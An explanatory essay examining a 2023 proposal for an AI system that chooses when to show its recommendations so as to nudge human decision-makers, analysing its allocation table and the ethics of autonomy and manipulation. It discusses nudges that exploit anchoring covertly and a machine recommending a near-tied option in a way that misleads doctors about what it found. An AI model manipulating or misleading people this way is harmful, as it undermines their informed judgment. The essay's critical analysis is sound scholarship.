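# Marianna Ganapini's Proposal for Value-Based Fast and Slow AI Nudging

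## What the proposal is and the ideas it builds on

Fast and Slow Collaborative AI, or FASCAI, is a proposed system in which a person and a machine make decisions together. The machine produces a recommendation for each problem, and a separate component, the nudging controller, chooses whether and when to show it to the person. In *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging*, Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues (2023) start from the idea that this timing changes how people think. Showing the recommendation immediately encourages quick acceptance. Showing it after the person has made a first decision encourages them to compare the two, and offering to show it makes them consider how sure they are. The controller picks one of these three nudges, or leaves the decision to the person or the machine alone, based on values that people set beforehand.

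The ten authors, three of them at IBM Research, posted the paper as a preprint in July 2023. They presented it on 21 August at a workshop in Macao on ethics and trust in human-AI collaboration, held alongside the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. It appeared that November in CEUR Workshop Proceedings' *Proceedings of the Workshop on Ethics and Trust in Human-AI Collaboration* (2023). Six of the ten authors also edited that volume, so publication there is fairly weak evidence of outside scrutiny. The paper contains a design, one worked example, seven research questions and short sketches of tests that the authors hoped to run, but it reports no experiment. In a summary for general readers, also titled *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging*, Ganapini (2023) acknowledges that several of those questions need answers before anyone can implement the architecture.

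Marianna Ganapini is a philosopher of mind who also works on applied AI ethics. In the Pondering AI interview *Ethical Control and Trust with Marianna B. Ganapini*, she said that people now ask about AI the questions she had studied in philosophy, such as what it means to think or to understand. According to ForHumanity's short biography *Marianna Ganapini*, she took part in an IBM research project on fast and slow thinking in AI under an agreement with Union College, where she taught; Francesca Rossi of IBM, a coauthor of the 2023 paper, led the project.

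### Nudges

The term "nudge" comes from *Nudge*, a 2008 book by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They call the background against which people choose "choice architecture". A nudge is any aspect of that background that predictably changes behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives" (quoted in Sunstein 2018, *Misconceptions about nudges*). Reminders, warnings and default rules are nudges, and so is a GPS device, which proposes a route but leaves the driver free to take another. Taxes, subsidies and fines don't qualify because they attach a material cost or reward to a choice.

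A machine that recommends a decision looks much like the GPS device. Ganapini and colleagues quote a shorter form of Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge, without the clause about incentives. The omission matters little for the design on paper, which includes no reward for agreeing with the machine or penalty for disagreeing. It could matter in a workplace if an employer counted how often staff overruled the machine and held it against them. Staff would then have an incentive to follow the recommendation, so it would no longer be a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense, even with every option still on the screen.

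### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists have long distinguished quick, nearly effortless thinking from slow, laborious thinking. Most readers know the two as System 1 and System 2, from Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 is mostly automatic and unconscious, relies on rules of thumb and often follows emotion. Adults use it when they immediately know what half of $100 is. System 2 is deliberate and needs attention, and people use it for long calculations.

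System 1 saves effort but makes some predictable mistakes. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) describes a standard example with two trays of marbles and a prize for drawing a red one. The small tray holds ten marbles, one of them red, which gives a 10% chance of winning. The large tray holds a hundred, nine of them red, which gives a 9% chance. People often choose the large tray because it has more red marbles.

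Nudges can work through System 1 or System 2 thinking. For System 1, Ganapini and colleagues give the example of a cafeteria that puts fruit and vegetables where they are easiest to reach and burgers and fries somewhere less visible. People tend to take what is in front of them, so more of them eat healthily without thinking about it. Graphic warnings on cigarette packets also act on System 1, but through fear rather than convenience. For System 2, they cite labels on packaged food that list calories, fats and sodium. Shoppers can reason about this information and draw their own conclusions.

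The two categories come from Sunstein (2016), *People Prefer System 2 Nudges (Kind Of)*, which defines System 1 nudges as those that target or benefit from automatic processing, and System 2 nudges as those that target or benefit from deliberation. Sunstein also calls System 2 nudges "educative" because they leave people better equipped to choose for themselves. Some critics hold that System 1 nudges weaken autonomy, but Sunstein doesn't conclude that designers should always educate. Sunstein (2017), in *Human Agency and Behavioral Economics*, points out that a noneducative nudge such as automatic enrolment in a savings plan frees people to spend scarce time and attention on their most pressing concerns. In the nationally representative US survey behind his 2016 article, most people preferred System 2 nudges in important contexts, but many switched when Sunstein asked them to assume that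 the System 1 nudge was significantly more effective.

FASCAI uses these categories but distinguishes them differently. In Sunstein's examples, the kind of thinking a nudge engages depends on its content. A frightening photograph engages one kind, and a table of nutrients engages the other. In FASCAI, both nudges present the same recommendation at different times, so evidence about cigarette packets and food labels doesn't directly apply. FASCAI relies on the further claim that the order of events can move a person from one mode of thought to the other. For the slow nudge, Ganapini and colleagues support this claim by citing studies in which people deliberated when they faced contradictory options. They call the step from those studies to their own design a conjecture.

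The underlying psychology is also less settled than the two labels suggest. De Neys reviews research on logic, morality and cooperation and finds no solid basis for the common assumption that people can reach certain answers only through deliberation. In one meta-analysis he cites, limiting deliberation or favouring intuition raised cooperative choices by only 3.1% on average. He also argues that the leading accounts of how people switch between intuition and deliberation are conceptually flawed because they rest on the same assumption.

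This makes it hard to check whether a FASCAI nudge has worked. Quick and careful thinking can lead to the same answer, so a person's acceptance of the recommendation doesn't show which of the two produced it. The slow nudge may still escape part of De Neys's criticism. Theories of switching have to explain how a reasoner can notice, before deliberating, a conflict with an answer that the theories assume only deliberation can supply. In FASCAI the machine supplies the rival answer, so the person can see the conflict without having to produce that answer.

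### Metacognition

Ganapini and colleagues add a third kind of nudge to Sunstein's two, aimed at metacognition, which is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. The term goes back to the psychologist John Flavell's work in the 1970s and covers judgments such as how much one knows about a subject or how confident one should be in an answer. In Ganapini and colleagues' account, people also use metacognition to assess a problem and their own competence, and then to decide whether to settle for a quick response or think harder.

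Their example is a phone or computer that asks whether its owner wants a reminder for a deadline. To answer sensibly, the owner has to consider whether they will remember the task unaided, and whether the coming weeks will be so busy that they are likely to forget. The question contains no advice about the task itself. In her summary, Ganapini adds that having to rate their confidence before attempting a maths problem may stop someone from taking on one that is too hard. FASCAI waits until the person has made an initial decision, then asks whether they would like to see the machine's recommendation.

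How well this kind of prompt works depends on how accurately people assess themselves. Someone who is wrong but confident will decline the help, while someone who is right but anxious may accept advice they didn't need. The authors recognise this problem and the time and effort that introspection takes, and they would reserve the metacognitive nudge for experts who can reliably judge their own abilities.

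### Anchoring and automation bias

The fast nudge depends on two known weaknesses in human judgment. One is anchoring, the pull that the first piece of information exerts on a later judgment. People who are first asked whether Gandhi was more than 114 years old when he died guess a much higher age at death than people who first heard the number 35. Amos Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1974 that this happens because people start from the number they are given and adjust too little.

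Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, a paper that Ganapini's group cites, express the same idea mathematically for a person who must choose between two answers with an AI's help. Three things bear on the choice: the evidence in the case, the machine's output, and what the person believed at the outset. Each can be written as a ratio that is above 1 if it favours the first answer and below 1 if it favours the second. The person's final odds are then proportional to

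(evidence)^α × (machine's output)^β × (prior belief)^γ

and they choose the first answer if the product exceeds 1. For a perfectly rational person all three exponents equal 1. Anchoring on the machine means that β is greater than 1, so that its output counts for more than it should, while the evidence and the prior belief count for less.

Take an invented example in which the evidence favours the second answer three to one, the machine's output favours the first two to one, and the person has no prior leaning. A rational person's odds for the first answer are 1/3 × 2, or about 0.67, so they go against the machine. If β is 2 and the other exponents are unchanged, the odds become 1/3 × 4, or about 1.33, and the person follows the machine.

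People may stop adjusting early because adjustment takes effort and they trade accuracy against time. Rastogi and colleagues tested this explanation with online participants who saw the AI's prediction first, and found that those with more time to decide were less anchored to it. The fast nudge in FASCAI uses anchoring deliberately, presenting the machine's recommendation immediately, before the person has had time to form a view, so that departing from it will be hard.

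Ganapini and colleagues are unusually open about using a bias in FASCAI's fast nudge. Sunstein objects to describing nudges as devices that exploit biases, partly because many of them, like the GPS device, help people who have no bias at all. His defence fits the fast nudge less well. Ganapini and colleagues write that without a significant anchoring effect they could not expect machine nudging to have the effects they hope for. They list the existence of this effect as an assumption that still has to be tested.

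Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations, according to the definition used in Romeo and Conti's (2025) review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. It overlaps with anchoring, and researchers have sometimes studied the two together, but their causes differ. Anchoring comes from what a person sees first, which can be an arbitrary number, while automation bias comes from trust in the machine. This difference matters for the slow nudge, in which the controller holds the recommendation back until the person has decided. The delay prevents that first decision from being anchored to the machine's recommendation, but someone who trusts machines too much can still drop a correct answer after seeing a different one. Ganapini and her co-authors see this risk when the machine's confidence is low, and suggest that the machine might then disclose its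 low confidence.

### Values as parameters

FASCAI is "value-based" because people decide what a particular decision environment should protect or promote, and those values guide the choice of nudges. The values that Ganapini and colleagues mention include decision quality, human agency, upskilling, speed, safety and privacy. Several can apply at once, so somebody has to rank them, and the ranking can change within a single setting. Speed may move above other values when time runs short, even if it ranked lower earlier in the day. Ganapini and colleagues also propose a feedback loop in which the people in charge may revise the controller's rules if decisions get worse or support for another value declines.

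The worked instance in the paper adopts three values:

- **Decision quality** means decisions better than the person or the machine would reach alone.
- **Human agency** means that people stay in control of their decisions as far as possible. The paper uses the term almost interchangeably with autonomy, a person's capacity to decide by their own reasoning.
- **Upskilling** means that people improve their own ability to think, reflect and introspect through working with the machine.

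Of these values, decision quality is why the controller looks at the machine's confidence and at the past performance of both the human and the machine. Agency and upskilling influence which nudge the paper's allocation table assigns to each combination of these inputs. Where speed matters most, the controller could use the same inputs with a different table.

"Parameter" has a looser meaning here than in mathematics. The paper includes no formula for turning a ranking of values into a choice of nudges, and no measure of how much agency is worth giving up for an improvement in quality. Designers would have to fill in the table by judgment, and two teams with the same ranking might fill it in differently. The paper is also vague about who ranks the values. It refers to values that "humans (we) have defined", which leaves open whether the person being nudged has any part in the ranking.

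Ganapini and colleagues' claim to novelty rests on how they combine ideas, many of which already existed. They say they know of no earlier work that fully adopts AI nudges based on the theory of fast and slow thinking, and none that offers a value-based framework for AI nudging. They also present metacognitive nudges as a new perspective on human-machine interaction. In 2016, Sunstein had classified nudges by whether they engage fast or slow thinking, and by 2020 Rastogi's group, several of them also at IBM Research, had studied anchoring to AI predictions and ways to reduce it. Eight of the ten authors had worked on SOFAI, an architecture in which a metacognitive component chooses between fast and slow problem-solvers inside a machine. FASCAI applies that arrangement to a person and a machine working together, and requires someone to state which values the nudging should serve before it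 starts.

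## How the system decides which nudge to use

FASCAI's three nudges differ in when the person sees the machine's recommendation. Ganapini and colleagues present each one as a short procedure.

With a System 1 nudge, the machine shows its recommendation immediately, and the person then makes the final decision. The authors expect automation bias and anchoring to lead most people to accept the recommendation.

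With a System 2 nudge, the person first makes a decision without any input from the machine. They then see the machine's recommendation and keep or change their decision. The recommendation prompts slow thinking only if it conflicts with the person's initial decision. If the two agree, it may make the person more certain.

A metacognitive nudge also starts with the person's initial decision. The machine then offers to show its recommendation, and discloses its confidence and track record. To choose whether to see the recommendation, the person has to judge how sure they are of their own decision. If they accept, they compare the two answers as they would after a System 2 nudge. The metacognitive nudge adds a choice and some information about the machine's reliability, so an experiment that compared the two nudges in this form couldn't show which addition caused a difference in the results.

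FASCAI can also vary the recommendation itself. When two options are about equally good, the machine may recommend either one, to confirm the person's choice or to make them consider an alternative. It can do this deliberately only after the person has made an initial decision. If the machine then recommends a different option, the person can't tell whether it rated their choice as worse.

### Five modes of interaction

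The three nudges lie between two modes without any nudge. Ganapini and her coauthors illustrate all five with online shopping, in order of increasing autonomy and mental effort for the shopper:

1. AI decides alone: the machine buys the product.
2. System 1 nudge: the machine puts a product in the shopper's cart, suggesting that they buy it.
3. System 2 nudge: the shopper puts a product in the cart, such as Gala apples, and the machine proposes an alternative, such as Fuji apples.
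4. Metacognitive nudge: the shopper puts a product in the cart, and the machine asks whether they would like to see alternatives.
5. Person decides alone: the shopper orders without any interaction with the machine.

Effort may not always increase in this order. A shopper who declines to see alternatives probably does less work than one who has to compare two kinds of apple. Designers can leave out some modes. The authors expect them to exclude the mode in which the AI decides alone where the risks are too high, and cite the high-risk settings in what was then the proposed European AI Act.

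### The controller and its allocation table

The nudging controller receives each problem and chooses one of the five modes. In the workshop version's diagram, the machine sends the controller a candidate solution and its confidence in that solution. The controller also takes into account whether the person or the machine has done better on similar problems. With three levels of confidence and two possible answers about past performance, there are six situations:

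| Machine's confidence | AI has the better record | Person has the better record |
|---|---|---|
| Low | System 2 nudge | Person decides alone |
| Medium | System 1 nudge | Metacognitive nudge |
| High | AI decides alone | System 2 nudge |

Suppose the AI has a better record than the person. When its confidence is low, Ganapini and colleagues want to help the person without pushing them towards a doubtful answer. They use a System 2 nudge, which lets the person think first and gives them a chance to improve on their past performance. They justify System 1 nudges by arguing that the recommendation is probably correct and the person would probably do badly alone. When the AI's confidence is high, it decides without consulting the person, who can still watch what it does and learn from it.

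If the person has the better record and the machine's confidence is low, the person decides without the machine's influence. When the machine's confidence is high, the System 2 nudge again lets the person think first, and the authors expect the comparison to make them more attentive. When its confidence is medium, the controller uses the metacognitive nudge, which the authors reserve for experts who can judge their own abilities. But a person can do better than the machine without being an expert or being good at self-assessment, especially if the machine is poor at the task. In a small study reported in *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023), participants' confidence did not correlate significantly with their accuracy.

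The six cells follow a pattern that the paper doesn't mention. On the five-mode scale, each increase in the AI's confidence moves the decision one step towards the AI. A better record moves it two steps, as much as going from low to high confidence. The System 2 nudge is in the middle of the scale, so it appears twice, once when the AI has a good record but low confidence and once when it has a weaker record but high confidence. The paper doesn't argue for giving the record this much weight.

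### A worked example

In this invented example, a reviewer and an AI independently judged the same 1,000 insurance claims, and their employer later established the right answers.

| AI's confidence | Claims | AI correct | Reviewer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 96% | 78% |
| Medium | 300 | 80% | 90% |
| Low | 200 | 60% | 70% |
| All claims | 1,000 | 84% | 80% |

If the controller relies on the AI's better overall record, it lets the AI decide new high-confidence claims alone, which is reasonable given the AI's 96% accuracy. For low-confidence claims, it uses a System 2 nudge, so the reviewer answers before seeing the AI's recommendation, which is right only 60% of the time.

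For medium-confidence claims, the controller uses a System 1 nudge, which makes it hard for the reviewer to go against the AI's recommendation, even though the reviewer is more accurate than the AI on these claims. If the reviewer always accepted the recommendation, they would get 240 out of 300 right instead of 270.

Comparing the records within each confidence level would avoid this. The controller would use a metacognitive nudge for medium-confidence claims and leave low-confidence claims to the reviewer. If the reviewer keeps their own answer whenever they answer first, the pair would get 890 out of 1,000 claims right, compared with 860 using the overall record. The AI alone would get 840 right, and the reviewer alone 800.

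The example also shows that counting the table's cells is a poor way to judge how much independence people keep. The authors want System 1 nudges "only when really needed", and only one cell in the table has one. But with the overall record, the AI decides 500 claims alone and the reviewer sees its recommendation first on another 300, so the reviewer forms an independent view on only 200.

CoDoC, a system from Google researchers, compares accuracy at each level of confidence in this way. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a tool for choosing between accepting an AI's reading of a medical image and deferring to clinicians. It learns from past cases, using the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' reading and the true diagnosis. On historical UK mammograms, CoDoC produced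 25% fewer false positives than the standard process with two readers, while detecting as many cancers. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) explains that CoDoC accepts the AI's reading when the AI is nearly certain that disease is present or absent, and defers to clinicians otherwise.

This supports comparing accuracy at each confidence level, but it doesn't support the nudges themselves, because CoDoC uses only the two modes in which either the AI or the human decides alone. The approach also doesn't work for every AI. Dvijotham and colleagues found that no way of deferring by confidence score would have significantly improved accuracy for two of the five commercial tuberculosis screening systems in the study.

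### A conflict between the text and the table

The paper contains two rules for when to use System 1 nudges. In the text, Ganapini and colleagues assign them to cases where the AI has the better record and is "highly confident". In the table, they assign them to medium confidence and let the AI decide alone at high confidence. Later in the text, they also let the AI decide alone at high confidence. When the AI has the better record, the text alone therefore has two modes for high confidence and none for medium confidence.

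The workshop version has the same inconsistency. In her September 2023 summary, Ganapini writes only that when confidence is high, "it is possible to allow the machine to make the final decision", which sounds more like an option than a rule.

The table is probably what the authors intended, because it covers every situation and follows the pattern described above. Still, their reason for System 1 nudges, that the recommendation is probably correct, fits high confidence better than medium. The choice between the two readings matters for whether the system respects autonomy. In the invented example, half of all claims fall in the disputed cell, and the reviewer has either the final say on them or no say, depending on the reading.

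### What the design leaves open

To build the controller, designers would have to define low, medium and high confidence. They would also need the machine's confidence scores to be calibrated, so that about 60% of the recommendations made with 60% confidence, for example, are correct. Ma and colleagues note that some models, including neural networks, need a further correction before their scores are calibrated. Overconfidence would be a serious problem in FASCAI, because each undeserved level of confidence would give the machine more influence over the decision.

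Choosing the cut-offs between levels is also difficult. Dvijotham and colleagues show that when past cases are few, many cut-offs can fit them equally well. CoDoC handles this by smoothing its estimates across nearby scores.

Designers would then have to define a "similar problem". A broad definition can hide differences in what people are good at, while a narrow one may leave too few past cases. Ma and colleagues worked out one solution for a task in which participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant judged 20 cases. The researchers fitted simple decision rules to their answers, let them correct the rules, and used these to predict how they would have answered the 10 past cases most similar to a new one. They then estimated the person's chance of being right on the new case as the average, over those 10 cases, of

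w × (1 if the predicted answer is correct, otherwise 0) + (1 − w) × 0.5, where w = 2 / (2 + d)

Here d measures how different the past case is from the new one. If d is 0, w is 1 and the past case counts fully. If d is 2, w is 0.5, so a correct answer counts as 0.75 and a wrong one as 0.25. A very different case counts as roughly 0.5 whether the answer was correct or wrong.

Ma and colleagues tested this with 30 people, in cases where either the person or the AI was right, but not both. Comparing the estimate with the AI's confidence identified the right one 76.4% of the time, while a rule that used only the AI's confidence did so 66.7% of the time. This modestly supports FASCAI's use of both inputs, though the comparison required extra work from every participant.

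It is also unclear how much better the AI must perform before the system limits a person's autonomy. In the text, Ganapini and colleagues limit autonomy only when the person has done "significantly worse" than the machine, but in the table they use a "greater than" sign, so any difference counts and a tie has no column. If the AI got 21 of 25 past problems right and the person 20, that one problem would move control two steps towards the machine. They also alternate between comparing the AI with "the human" and with "humans", so it is unclear whether a skilled individual would keep more control than an average colleague.

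Finally, designers have to settle conflicts between values, for which the paper has no formula. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used an explicit weight. Their system helped people choose exercises for fictional clients. For each choice it could offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on request. From the decisions of 142 people, it learned which kind of help maximised

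(1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy later, without help

The system considers only the current decision when λ is 0 and only learning when λ is 1. With accuracy as the goal, it tended to show recommendations when the AI was right and withhold help when it was wrong. The researchers had given the system information about whether the AI was right, a simplification they call unrealistic. With learning as the goal, the system chose explanations alone or help on request more often for people with little inclination towards demanding thinking than for others. Help on request resembles the metacognitive nudge, except that the person makes no initial decision.

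Designers who use a weight like λ must put a number on the value of learning. Other people can see and dispute that number, whereas FASCAI's table contains only the result of the designers' judgment. Choosing a weight still doesn't settle how much learning is worth.

### Changing the priorities

Ganapini and her coauthors don't show what the table would look like if speed or safety came first. The last two columns here are illustrations of how designers might change it:

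| Situation | Original table | Speed first | Safety first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's record better, low confidence | System 2 nudge | System 1 nudge | System 2 nudge |
| AI's record better, medium confidence | System 1 nudge | AI decides alone | System 2 nudge |
| AI's record better, high confidence | AI decides alone | AI decides alone | System 2 nudge |
| Person's record better, low confidence | Person decides alone | Person decides alone | Person decides alone |
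| Person's record better, medium confidence | Metacognitive nudge | Person decides alone | System 2 nudge |
| Person's record better, high confidence | System 2 nudge | System 1 nudge | System 2 nudge |

The speed-first version removes every mode in which the person may have to decide twice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested how the timing of AI advice affected 316 people solving puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. Under time pressure, participants were fastest when they saw the advice before deciding, but they also over-relied on it most. The researchers didn't find this pattern without time pressure. The speed-first table is therefore most dangerous at low confidence, where the advice is least reliable. Designers might keep the System 2 nudge there, since Swaroop and colleagues suggest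 slowing people down when the AI may be wrong.

Switching back to the original table might not restore people's earlier habits. In another experiment, with 159 participants, the same researchers alternated periods with and without a timer. Once people had worked under time pressure, their behaviour stayed fairly stable after the timer was gone.

The safety-first version never lets the AI decide alone, and usually has the person and the AI judge independently. It also replaces the metacognitive nudge, so that a confident but mistaken person can't skip a warning. This isn't automatically safer, because the reviewer could introduce errors by overruling correct recommendations. In the invented example, the AI is right on 96% of high-confidence claims and the reviewer on 78%.

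Ganapini and colleagues propose a feedback loop that would let the people in charge change the table when results get worse. To judge decision quality, they have to know which decisions were right, which can take years. In the UK mammography data used to test CoDoC, establishing who had cancer took 39 months of follow-up.

The loop also needs a fair record of the person's ability, which some modes can't supply. When the AI decides alone, the controller gets no information about how the person would have done. After a System 1 nudge, the recommendation has already influenced the person's decision, so someone who accepts every recommendation will appear as accurate as the machine.

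In the invented example, the controller would see the reviewer's independent answers only on low-confidence claims. If it updated their record from those answers, their accuracy would appear to drop from 80% to 70% without any change in ability. Someone who began with the weaker record could improve and still have trouble showing it. One remedy would be to have people decide a random sample of cases alone, which would mean accepting some extra errors. SOFAI, the related architecture for choosing between solvers inside a machine, has a comparable check. As Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues (2025) explain in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, it re-solves past problems with its slow solver alone and uses the results to adjust later choices.

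## When a nudge respects autonomy and when it manipulates

FASCAI gives the machine much more influence over some decisions than over others. Ganapini and colleagues argue that it can do this and still respect the autonomy of the people it nudges. Their argument runs through several parts of the paper and has five premises:

1. Nudges leave every option open, and a nudged person can opt out fairly easily.
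2. System 1 nudges work mostly unconsciously, so they do little to support autonomous choice.
3. System 2 and metacognitive nudges engage the person's own reasoning, so they do support it.
4. System 1 nudges are therefore justified only where the machine is probably right and the person would probably do badly alone.
5. People decide in advance which values the nudging should serve.

Ganapini and her coauthors accept that FASCAI limits freedom of choice where the machine has the better record. They claim only that people are not "completely deprived of their autonomy" in those cases, and even this modest claim depends heavily on how easily people can opt out.

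### Opting out

To support the claim that people can always opt out, Ganapini and her coauthors cite a medical ethics paper, Saghai's (2013) *Salvaging the concept of nudge*. Its standard is stricter than theirs, because it requires both that all the options stay available and that the person can resist the influence with almost no effort. The person must be able to notice the pressure and stop themselves from giving in, and nothing in the situation may seriously interfere with either ability. Saghai calls an influence a "behavioural prod", not a nudge, if it works through quick, shallow thinking and leaves the options open but is hard to resist.

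The System 1 nudge may well be a prod. Its designers want to use anchoring "to make it difficult for the human to deviate" from the recommendation, so the better it works, the harder it is to resist. Saghai lists time pressure and submission to perceived authority among the things that weaken resistance. The nudge could involve both, since the person has no time to form a view first and the advice comes from a machine with a better record.

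Ganapini and colleagues could reply that the nudge sets no deadline after the recommendation appears, so someone with an hour to check it can still reject it. They could also point out that Saghai doesn't rule out anchoring. One campaign truthfully told students in Montana that 81% of them had four or fewer alcoholic drinks a week, and he accepts it as a nudge although it worked partly through anchors. In his view, accurate information lets people rely safely on mental shortcuts.

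This is a reasonable defence if people have time to check and the recommendations are reliable. But Rastogi's group found that more time weakens anchoring, so it also weakens the nudge. The allocation table does not guarantee reliable recommendations either. In the invented insurance example, it assigns System 1 nudges to claims on which the AI is less accurate than the reviewer.

Another difficulty is that the recommendation arrives before the person has a view. Saghai's article excludes influences on people who have no relevant preference, goal or belief, because they have nothing to resist with. In a reply to critics, *The concept of nudge and its moral significance* (2013), he concedes that such influences may or may not be easy to resist. Professionals rarely lack all relevant beliefs. An insurance reviewer who hasn't read a claim still knows the rules, so they may notice a bad recommendation.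 Novices have less knowledge to draw on, and they are also more likely to have the weaker record that leads the controller to use a System 1 nudge.

Calling the System 1 nudge a prod doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Saghai treats the degree of control as morally relevant but not decisive. He would allow fairly controlling influences on minor everyday choices, but even a nudge may be too much influence on choices that shape a person's life, such as some about reproduction or the end of life. The allocation table doesn't consider how much a decision matters to the person, so a hospital would have to add that itself.

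The contrast between fast and slow thinking is also too sharp. Saghai points out that people often control themselves through habit and can detect a conflict with their goals without conscious thought. An experienced reviewer might reject a bad recommendation at a glance, and that quick judgment would still be their own. And deliberation can start from a misleading comparison.

### Applying a definition of manipulation

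*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to understand what was affecting them. Persuasion and coercion are different because people usually know when someone is trying to persuade or coerce them.

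On this definition, only some nudges are manipulative. Susser and coauthors see nothing manipulative in nutrition labels, which help people reflect, but find it plausible that arranging a cafeteria to favour healthy food is manipulative. Ganapini and colleagues use the same examples, with nutrition labels as a System 2 nudge and the cafeteria arrangement as a System 1 nudge.

FASCAI's System 1 nudge is intentional and exploits anchoring, so it fits the definition of manipulation if it is also covert. Users can see the recommendation but not the reason for its timing. A regular user may notice that recommendations sometimes come first and sometimes later, yet have no easy way to learn that an early one is meant to make disagreement hard. Unless someone explains this, the nudge is covert and therefore manipulative.

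The System 2 nudge usually doesn't manipulate, because it lets the person compare two views openly. The person may still trust the machine too much, but the nudge doesn't depend on that weakness to work.

The metacognitive nudge is the most open of the three, because it presents the person with a question and shows the machine's confidence and track record. The offer of a recommendation has nothing to do with the answer the person has just given, but it could still mislead someone who takes it as a hint that they have made a mistake. Designers could prevent this misunderstanding by explaining that the offer doesn't depend on the answer.

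The machine's likely accuracy can count as a reason to accept some loss of autonomy from a System 1 nudge, but it doesn't show that no loss has occurred. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that even well-meant manipulation does harm, because it damages the process of deciding, whatever the outcome. They allow that a large enough benefit can outweigh the harm, such as when manipulating someone is the only way to save their life. But they expect such cases to be rare, and FASCAI would use System 1 nudges routinely.

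A simple improvement would be for the machine to show its recommendation early and add that it has been right on 90% of similar cases, compared with 75% for the person. That would give the person a reason to defer, which they could examine and reject. Ganapini and colleagues include the track record in the metacognitive nudge but not in their procedure for the System 1 nudge, where it would be more useful.

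### Recommending one of two similar options

FASCAI can recommend either of two similarly good options, which can mislead people. Suppose the machine scores treatment A's expected benefit at 0.81 and treatment B's at 0.79, and its designers treat any gap below 0.05 as a tie. A doctor chooses A, and the machine recommends B to make the doctor think again. The doctor will probably assume that B scored higher, when it scored slightly lower.

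Confirmation can mislead too. If the doctor had chosen B and the machine had then recommended B because the doctor did, the doctor might mistake the recommendation for independent support.

Both cases come close to deception, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum treat as a form of manipulation that works by planting false beliefs. On Saghai's account, misleading people also makes influence harder to resist, because they lower their guard when they expect an authority to be truthful. "Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging" doesn't discuss the problem. The best defence of the proposal is that either treatment is acceptable, so the doctor loses little by switching. That limits the damage to the patient, but the doctor still has a false belief about what the machine found.

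An honest message would be, "The machine rates A and B about equally. Have you considered B?" This might prompt less thought than open disagreement, since the System 2 nudge relies on conflict between two answers. But it would preserve the doctor's trust in the word "recommendation".

### Who sets the values, and who decides

Ganapini and colleagues say that people generally accept nudges towards values they recognise as good for themselves or for society, such as health and privacy. This is a plausible defence of a public health campaign, but it is less convincing for an online shop, where the retailer may set the values and the shopper may never see them. Setting values in advance limits what the machine can do, but it protects the autonomy of the person being nudged only if they helped choose those values or would agree with them.

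Workplaces fall in between. An insurer can legitimately tell its reviewers to put accuracy ahead of speed, and the reviewers have accepted a job in which someone else sets such priorities. Accepting the job less clearly means agreeing to hidden influence on their judgment. Saghai also warns that an influence can be easy to resist and still be wrong, because the person exerting it may have no standing to do so.

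One remedy is to let people fill in the allocation table themselves, or at least let them switch off the System 1 nudge. A doctor who knows that tiredness causes mistakes might ask to see the machine's advice first at the end of a night shift. Saghai calls this a self-nudge, where a person acts at one time to influence themselves at another. This remedy would answer most of the objection, although an employer might not want to give staff that much control.

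When the machine has a better record than the person and high confidence, it decides alone. The defence that the person can opt out doesn't apply here, because they have no decision to make. In Saghai's terms, this eliminates a choice, which is fully controlling. Designers can exclude this mode in risky settings. In other settings, the person can still learn by watching the machine but has no say in what it decides.

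Delegation offers a better defence. People who set up automatic bill payments no longer decide on each bill, yet few would say they have lost their autonomy, because they chose the arrangement and can cancel it. FASCAI could work the same way if people agreed to hand over a class of decisions and could take them back. As the paper describes it, however, the controller hands over the decisions rather than the person.

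The paper's five-mode scale correctly gives people even less control when a machine takes the decision than when it uses a System 1 nudge. But a machine that openly takes a decision doesn't manipulate anyone, while a System 1 nudge may leave a person believing that they used their own judgment.

### Hypernudging and children

Ganapini expressed more concern about AI nudging in *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (Ganapini and Panai, 2023). She and Panai discuss systems, such as social media feeds and video games, that use large amounts of personal data to adapt what each user sees. They call this AI-nudging, and other writers call it hypernudging. Such a system may learn to nudge people to reach some other goal, such as keeping them online, without anyone designing the nudge.

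They focus on children and teenagers, who have less self-control, less settled values and more trouble understanding what they see. Adults, they write, can often overcome a nudge if they want to, while research suggests that children rarely can. This fits FASCAI's claim about opting out, but being able to overcome a nudge is a lower standard than Saghai's, which requires that people can resist it effortlessly.

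The framework is a long list of questions for auditors to ask companies. They cover whether developers can recognise nudges, whether the company catalogues them, whether the system creates new ones for individual children, and whether the screen shows when nudging is happening. Ganapini and Panai present the framework as groundwork for a full audit and acknowledge that nobody has yet shown it works in practice.

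In the 2024 Pondering AI interview, Ganapini explained why hypernudging is harder to detect and control than ordinary nudging. With an ordinary nudge, a designer chooses one setting for everyone. A hypernudge can vary between users and over time, possibly without a human deciding that it should, and it can reach very large numbers of people. Even someone who suspects manipulation may be unable to prove it.

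FASCAI is more controlled than hypernudging because it selects from three known nudges using a table that people wrote, although it adapts to the individual's record. Its proposed feedback loop could bring it closer to hypernudging if the system rewrote the table instead of the people in charge. The proposal leaves some room for this by suggesting that feedback would help the controller "evolve over time".

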